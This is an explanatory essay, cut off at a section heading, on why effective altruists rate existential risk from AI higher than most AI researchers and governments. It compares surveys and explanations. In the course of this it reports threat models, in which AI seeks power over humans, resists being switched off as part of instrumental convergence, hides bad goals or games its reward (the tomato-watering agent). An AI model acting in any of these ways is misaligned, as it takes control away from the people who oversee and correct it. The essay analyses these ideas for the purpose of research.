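# Why effective altruists worry more about superintelligent AI than most AI researchers and governments do

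## What the disagreement is and which explanations are on offer

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Since the mid-2010s a growing part of it has counted superintelligent AI among the greatest dangers humanity faces, while most AI researchers ranked other worries higher and most governments paid the matter little attention. In December 2021 Ozzie Gooen, a researcher active in the movement, put the puzzle to its online forum in a post titled *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*

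AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, and several companies were by then saying openly that they meant to build it. Gooen reasoned that a company that got there well ahead of its rivals might be able to talk people into almost anything, break into weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy and obstruct anyone else's attempt. If a firm had announced "a private nuclear arsenal", he would have expected somebody to react, but he heard "crickets" after the AGI announcements. The idea was already well known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both talked about the subject in public.

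Some readers replied that the companies were ridiculously overconfident, and the main response on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was that AGI was a pipe dream. Gooen's answer mostly restated the dispute. He said that many effective altruists gave the companies a legitimate chance within 10 to 50 years, that almost everyone else was very sceptical, and that he was somewhere in between. Other readers attributed governments' silence to incompetence. Gooen half agreed, but thought that official inattention can end quickly, particularly in the United States, so incompetence might explain the silence only temporarily. He was less certain about the suggestion that AGI would arrive gradually and give no company a dominant lead. He was reluctant to put more than 70% on a few companies gaining such a lead and real global power with it, but he doubted that anyone could be sure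 of building AGI without creating an international security problem. Bostrom had already argued, in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), that the change would be pivotal whether it was abrupt or gradual, though this leaves open whether one company would control AGI.

Peter Wildeford, another forum member, asked what it would look like if the US government were concerned. Gooen imagined politicians discussing AGI in public, intelligence officers asking a lot of questions at AGI meetups, early legislation that named the issue, agency reports on possible scenarios, and the government hiring AGI specialists. Governments have since moved some way in that direction. The *Timeline of AI safety* records a first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and new safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

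### The ideas behind the worry

*What is effective altruism?*, the movement's own introduction, describes effective altruism as a search for problems that are large, tractable and unfairly neglected. The search led early on to global health, where the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that insecticide-treated bednets and similar programmes could save a child's life for about $5,500. It also leads to causes that other people find odd, such as AI risk. When the introduction appeared, a couple of hundred researchers were working on keeping advanced AI in line with human values, while tens of thousands were working to make AI more powerful. Effective altruists see that imbalance as a reason in itself to work on the problem. Their method therefore explains part of their disagreement with everyone else. If governments had already been spending heavily on AI risk, the movement would have had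 less reason to favour the cause, however dangerous the technology.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important moral tasks people now have. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism* that "long-run" can mean thousands or even millions of years. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which far-future effects are the most important feature of what people do today. Elliott Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* sets out their arithmetic. A 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, at ten billion lives a century, gives 100 trillion expected future lives. Once Greaves and MacAskill allow for space settlement and digital minds, they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. On that estimate, spending $100 on detecting large asteroids saves about 300,000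 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 if the money goes to the best charities that help people now. Critics call it fanatical to let tiny probabilities of enormous value determine what people should do, and Greaves and MacAskill treat this as one of the most pressing objections. People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism, because with eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among them.

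In the late 1990s, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The standard account of how machines might reach that level dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and that each improvement would help them find the next. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

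Why expect a catastrophe, though? Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes a leading version of the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six steps, and concerns the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that act as agents, pursuing goals of their own.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
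3. Aligned systems, which want what their makers intended, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control or potential.

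Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of six numbers. Moderate differences at each step can therefore produce a large difference in the result. For example, a person who gives every step 80% ends up at 26%, while a person who gives every step 50% ends up below 2%, a difference of a factor of about seventeen.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that this does not make an agent seek it whatever the consequences. Money would further many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Step 5 requires machines that care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity. He finds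 the known cases of misaligned AI far too mild to support this. In one, an agent rewarded for minimising visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. Its answer is decent evidence that language models understand what people object to, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do when acting on its own. Thorstad himself grants that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

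### How the worry entered the movement

The worry is older than effective altruism. Bostrom argued in 2003 that delaying technological progress could cost an astronomical number of future lives. *The misfit prodigy* describes how, in 2005, he got a small share of a donation of more than £70 million to Oxford to start the Future of Humanity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known figure at the Singularity Institute, contributed a chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), to a volume that Bostrom co-edited. The readers of LessWrong, a group blog about clear thinking, shared the concern. The founders of effective altruism were mostly philosophers and donors who wanted to relieve poverty, and they settled on the name only in 2011. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* describes a large overlap between them and LessWrong readers,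 and credits *Superintelligence* with turning many effective altruists towards AI safety.

The best-documented convert to concern about AI risk is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. GiveWell (2010) told donors on its blog that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong opportunity to do good, though the writer was open to changing his mind in either direction. Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) called the institute's claims wrong and poorly argued, and rejected the idea that a small chance of its being right was reason enough to fund it. In a reply posted with the critique, the institute's leadership conceded that his objections were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder, and he announced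 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that AI risk would be a major priority that year.

In *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better* (2023), the critic Mollie Gleiberman argues that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, deliberately embedded their programme in effective altruism and recast their optimism as a concern for safety. Her account fits the order of events, since the ideas came early and from outside the movement, but it fits less well with Karnofsky's years of public resistance.

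### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Gooen asked about what governments did, but most people answered with their views on how likely AGI was. Government action, the likelihood of AGI and the priority people give to a danger are separate matters.

People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and about where it should rank among other worries. A researcher may give human extinction a 5% chance and still want to deal first with harms that AI is causing today. Much of the quarrel inside the field is about priorities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-Ethics community", which concentrates on immediate harms, from an "AI-Safety community" concerned with existential threats. A longtermist may think a catastrophe is unlikely and still make it the top priority, because they believe that even a 1% risk to the whole future outweighs everything else.

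The gap in action concerns money, careers and laws, and people's beliefs don't always predict what they do about these. One commenter under Gooen's post suggested that reasonable officials see the case but cannot act on it, because they have to win the next election and voters regard superintelligence as dinner-party talk. Another, David Manheim, argued that the Defense Department could not respond publicly to a private company's plans even if it noticed them, since that would look like meddling in domestic policy. If they are right, the silence that puzzled Gooen is weak evidence of what anyone in government believed.

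### Five explanations and what each would lead one to expect

The two sides may simply know different things. If so, researchers who read the arguments for concern should become more worried, and well-informed sceptics should be rare. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found some support for this, as the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. But people read up on what already worries them, so this correlation cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. An experiment that gives everyone the same material can test whether reading it makes them more worried.

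Another possible explanation is that the two sides know the same things but differ over how much evidence a warning needs. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk that a species-threatening technology should carry. That standard puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. The obvious objection is that it would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but his reply depends on those probabilities being sound, and many sceptics refuse to take them seriously. If standards of evidence explain the gap, disagreement should persist through long discussion, even between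 people who can state each other's case fairly. The same people should also split over other speculative dangers, and sceptics should respond more to incidents and demonstrations than to essays.

Social explanations attribute the worry to who joins the movement and whom its members talk to. If selection were the whole explanation, effective altruists would already be worried when they joined, or would be people who worry easily. If members persuade one another, worry should grow with time in the movement and correlate more closely with friendships than with technical training. One computer science student wrote under Gooen's post that "nobody I have ever met outside of the EA sphere" believes in an AI takeover within decades. The circles were small. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic,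 was among the advisers who went with Karnofsky to meet the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) in 2013.

If incentives explain the disagreement, people with something to gain should express different views from people without, or people should say different things in public than they do anonymously. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried before there was much money to be had, so grants and jobs don't explain well how the worry began, though they may explain a good part of its later spread. For politicians the relevant reward is re-election, which affects what they do more than what they privately believe.

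Unlike the other four explanations, values directly explain only a difference in priorities. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations has a reason to give preventing extinction a higher priority, but no reason to think extinction more likely. So if values are the main cause of the disagreement, the two sides should give similar probabilities but disagree about priorities. A large gap in the probabilities would need another explanation, unless caring about an outcome distorts people's estimates of it.

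The five explanations are hard to separate in practice. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, found that members who gave AI risk a high priority tended to agree with longtermism, which suggests that values matter. These members were also more comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects and less willing to defer to mainstream experts, which suggests that standards of evidence matter. They were more engaged with the movement too, which suggests a role for networks. Karnofsky's change of mind also fits several explanations. He had known the basic idea since 2007, but at first guessed that experts had strong, unwritten reasons for being unconcerned. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, reports that he got to know the AI field better and concluded that no academic discipline held the relevant expertise, which fits the explanation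 based on information. Over the same years he also grew closer to effective altruists and more willing to trust simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions, and he says that these changes contributed to one another.

Each explanation can also be turned on either side:

| Explanation | Turned on the unworried | Turned on the worried |
|---|---|---|
| Information | They have never met the arguments in a serious form | They have built few AI systems and overrate them |
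| Standards of evidence | They want proof that could only come too late | They trust a chain of reasoning that no experiment has checked |
| Selection and networks | Enthusiasts for AI go into the field and hear few doubts from colleagues | People drawn to questions about the end of the world join EA and hear few doubts from friends |
| Incentives | Salaries and elections reward optimism, or silence | Grants and standing in the movement reward alarm |
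| Values | They discount people who do not exist yet | They count those people so heavily that small risks swamp everything else |

None of this settles who is right about AI. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They may be right about who benefits, but the machine could still be dangerous. Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on motive unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the shuttle's boosters, had warned against launching in the cold. Pressure from NASA, which wanted to launch, explains why Thiokol's managers overruled them, but the decision was wrong because of the state of the seals.

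## What surveys show about the size of the gap

In January 2024, headlines said that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave between 5 and 24 October 2023. The journal version was published in October 2025, so the answers are two years older than its date suggests.

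Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to the survey's critics. To get that many, the group paid respondents $50 each, around $100,000 in total.

### Probabilities from AI researchers

Nearly every respondent was asked about extinction twice. In the first question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

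Near the end, each person got one of three more direct questions at random:

- What probability do you put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species? The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and 47% of people gave at least 10%.
- What probability do you put on the same outcome coming from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"? The median of 661 answers was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.
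- What probability do you put on the outcome in the first question within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

The higher median in the second result could be due to chance. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median was 10% rather than 5%. Different people answered the two questions, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. On the broader question, 47% did so, compared with 51% on the question about losing control.

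AI researchers as a group do not dismiss the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the first of the three questions. This is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

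Other answers suggest where many respondents disagree with the argument for catastrophe. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the case for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. Grace's team also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent rated only one of them, taking actions to attain power, as less than 50% likely. That is the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument and the one that Thorstad attacks.

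The median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and at 2% in a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved up from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and it apparently led researchers to expect powerful AI sooner without making them think it more dangerous.

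AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and seems not to have published the results. Grace's reply to critics described them as "coming soon", and she said much the same on the EA Forum on 30 July 2025, in reply to a request for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models Grace's first extinction question and still used the 1,321 human answers from 2023 for comparison. The best probability figures for AI researchers are therefore three years old, and much has happened in AI since then.

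### The dispute over Grace's method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some assumed high-level machine intelligence would be built. The question with five outcomes does assume this, but the three direct questions do not, and respondents expressed at least as much worry when answering them.

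If sceptics like him find the questions silly and don't respond, the people who do respond will be more worried than the field as a whole. Grace knows of a few such cases. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the share of researchers giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change.

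Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated the effect of a stronger response bias in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the EA Forum post announcing the results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall from about 40% of respondents to about 20% of the field. The median estimate would fall below 5%.

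Grace's best evidence against a threefold bias is that most people deciding whether to take part could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. About 15% of the people who looked at questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the later question, the median would still be 5%.

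Members of the AI safety community were probably more willing than others to take part, as Grace concedes. But only about 10% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so no more than about that share can have been safety researchers. Respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of catastrophe but answered less often than average, which biased the results towards less worry. Some bias towards the worried surely remains, but it is hard to see how it could be large enough to produce the 5% median.

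The other objection is that nobody should ask for these probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) object that Grace's questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They add that the questions shed "very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers", and point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

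Their complaint about diversity doesn't fit the published results very well. Grace and colleagues report a huge spread of opinion on almost every question, and they also asked about misinformation, inequality, biased systems and several other dangers. The complaint about expertise is stronger, since Grace's team say themselves that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. The answers about dates show how unreliable the forecasts can be. Some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every *task*, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same event, and their date was 2116.

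Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what will happen. She would rather have the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also thinks that even rough numbers refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The data are good enough to support that modest conclusion. The 5% figure held up under several wordings of the question, unlike the dates, but it is still a poor basis for calculation. A researcher who has never had to distinguish 5% from 0.5% may write 5% and mean 0.5%. That kind of error is less likely to explain why four or five in ten respondents wrote at least 10%.

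### What researchers name as their greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had written papers on AI posted to a large online archive since 2020. This population is much wider than Grace's and includes people who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study them. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the 7.6% response rate that the team reports, and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

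O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for a probability. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. They call this a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative dangers, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

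The 3.4% depends a good deal on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. For example, it filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, though the person who wrote it may well have had a catastrophe in mind. The five categories add up to 12%, more than any single worry in the table, but that is an upper limit because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these people surely meant something milder. A consistent comparison would also merge the categories for bad or careless use of AI, which nearly a quarter of answers mentioned. The fair reading is that between 3% and 12% of researchers were thinking mainly of this kind of danger, and that most were thinking about what other people will do with AI.

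Doubts about AGI do not fully explain the low figure. When the team asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining the term, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but the shares were only 5% and 1%. Most researchers who expect AGI evidently worry more about other things.

The team also compared researchers by employer, which bears on the idea that salaries make researchers more optimistic. Researchers at companies agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as that idea predicts. They also mentioned jobs (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%) more often, and almost none mentioned the environment. The team reports no difference between sectors in worry about existential risk. Grace found a median of at least 5% in both industry and academia. Neither comparison separates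 the few companies trying to build AGI from the rest of industry, so both could miss an effect that exists only at those companies.

The AAAI's 2025 survey asked 475 people mainly about the direction of research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The first figure measures doubt about one route to AGI, though people often cite it as scepticism about AGI itself. Both people who find talk of superintelligence absurd and people who are terrified of superintelligence could share the preference in the second. Neither figure measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

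### How a 5% median and a 3% top worry fit together

Karanam, writing for the University College London team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". But asking people for their greatest worry cannot rule out lesser ones. Imagine a researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and who is certain that people are already using it for fraud. She would write 5% if a survey asked for a probability, but "misuse" if it asked for her greatest worry. If the whole field thought as she does, Grace would find a median of 5% and O'Donovan would find nobody who put existential risk first.

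Grace's own survey, which produced the alarming headlines, shows the same pattern. Her team asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven dangers deserves over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. When the team ranked the dangers by extreme concern alone, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly came seventh, below deepfakes, dictators and inequality.

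Another set of questions asked about a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI may do exactly what a person asks and still miss what they meant. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In 2023, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, though the survey defined safety research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks.

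An effective altruist who ranks risks by multiplying probabilities by stakes would find this baffling. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, and hardly any other worry about AI comes close. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries this way. They may think the danger is too far off to work on yet, which would fit their answers about Russell's problem. Or, as the London team's criticism implies, the 5% may not be a belief they would act on.

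### AI safety leaders and ordinary effective altruists

A small survey from February 2026 covers the most worried group. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on catastrophic risk, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

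The 59 leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. In an earlier survey of 44 people in the field, estimates also varied widely, with staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute giving much higher ones than the rest. Still, the lowest answer among the 59 leaders, 5%, was the same as the median AI researcher's in Grace's survey.

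Some of the disagreement was about what the words mean. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A third thought most of the danger would come from events such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

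Attendees rated where extra effort should go on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI seizes power on its own account, and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards doing more about misaligned takeover, and the others leaned towards doing less. This community already puts a lot of effort into misalignment, so the answers don't mean that its leaders have stopped worrying about it.

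The sample consists of people who work on catastrophic risk, and one critic called the event an echo chamber. Survey results can also depend heavily on who attends an event. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of Grace's first question. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That is about twice the median of the AI safety leaders. The two questions differed in several ways, but the comparison suggests that people can give very high estimates without working in AI safety or knowing much about it.

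Ordinary effective altruists are a different population from the people at the summit. The EA Survey's questions on causes measure priority, not probability, so the results can't be compared with the summit's 25%. They do show that the movement is divided over AI. More engaged members tend to give AI risk a higher priority, so the many people on the movement's edges, who may have joined to give money to global health, must care less about AI than the core does. The people at the summit are at the far end of that range, so their 25% doesn't represent the opinion of effective altruists in general, just as the views of AI company founders don't represent those of AI researchers.

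### The results side by side

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Time limit | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, five outcomes | 2,704 authors at top AI venues, October 2023 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | None ("in the long run") | Share of 100% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, direct question | 1,321 of the same | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Probability | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
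| Grace and colleagues, loss of control | 661 of the same | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | Probability | Median 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, with a deadline | 655 of the same | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Probability | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, summer 2024 | Whatever worries them most | None | One free-text answer | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
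| AAAI members | 475 people, published 2025 | AGI from scaling up current approaches | None given | Degrees of likelihood | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Probability | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The twenty-point difference between 5% and 25% is not a like-for-like comparison. The summit's question covered every cause of ruin, not just AI, which should raise its answers. It also stopped at 2100, which should lower them compared with answers to Grace's questions that have no deadline. The surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progressed quickly in that time. The closest match is Grace's question with a 100-year limit, and the leaders' median is five times the median for that question.

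The gap is smaller when means are compared. The leaders' mean of 34% is only about twice the 16.2% from Grace's direct question, because the researchers' average includes a good number of people who are very worried. The better comparison depends on its purpose, since the median describes a typical member of each group, while the mean is closer to what a policymaker would get by giving every expert's estimate equal weight. By the mean, AI researchers at large look much more alarmed than people usually suppose.

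The groups differ far more in their priorities than in their probability estimates. Everyone at the summit had put existential risk at or near the centre of their work, while at most about one in eight of O'Donovan's respondents named anything like it as their main worry. A two- or fivefold difference in probability can hardly explain that by itself, so values or standards of evidence probably matter too. But values cannot be the whole explanation, because the probability estimates also differ.

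Timing probably accounts for some of the difference in priority. The summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, defined by the organisers as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The researchers in Grace's survey gave 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording, for machines able to do everything. They were judging a more demanding standard and answered before much of the recent progress, so part of this gap is an artefact too. Still, people who expect AGI in seven years have more reason to drop other work than people who expect it next century.

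### Opinion since 2024

More recent surveys suggest that researchers have become more cautious, but none repeats the earlier questions, and differences in wording and samples could produce much of the apparent change. In 2023 Grace's team asked respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. In the summer of 2024 four in ten of O'Donovan's respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, Tech Brew (2025) reported. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

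In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement suggests that worry about losing control of AI isn't limited to outsiders, but it can't replace a survey because it doesn't show what employees who didn't sign think.

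There is much less survey evidence on governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers people in and around the American security establishment. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who presented the findings, said that most of them expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, and that a sizable minority feared humans losing control of AI. A group of 111 people with an interest in the subject cannot represent the views of a government. But if their views are at all common among officials, effective altruists and governments now differ more in what they do than in what they believe.

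## Whether knowing the arguments makes researchers more worried

The simplest explanation for the gap is that most AI researchers have never encountered a serious version of the case for concern. To test this, Severin Field asked researchers both what they knew and what they believed about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the answers of 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 whom Field emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA:AI, the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that Field was doing at the time.

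### What Field's respondents knew and believed

Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and of 63% for instrumental convergence (70% among academics).

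Instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument, applies to survival as well as to power. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. The abstract overstates their ignorance by reporting that only 21% had "heard of" the idea.

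People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control by itself, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew the term "instrumental convergence" even a little, so at least 14% of respondents agreed with the claim without knowing the term.

Field found that beliefs about AI formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view, people who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. In the second, the "uncontrollable agent" view, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At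 least a fifth of respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated.

These are the average answers by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
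|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

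The groups differ least on self-preservation, the idea that researchers are missing according to Field's vocabulary test. They differ far more on whether an off switch would solve the problem. This gives the information explanation some support, because a researcher who expects AIs to protect themselves but still trusts the switch may not have followed the argument through. But the groups also differ widely on how far away AGI is and whether present methods can get there. Those are judgements about the technology, which reading about AI safety can't settle.

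The safety column is weak evidence. Every figure in it is a multiple of one-seventh, so it probably comes from seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the one fellowship. By the same reasoning, the industry column probably comes from fourteen people. The exact size of the difference is unreliable, but its direction is believable because larger surveys also find safety specialists more worried.

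### What a correlation of −0.23 amounts to

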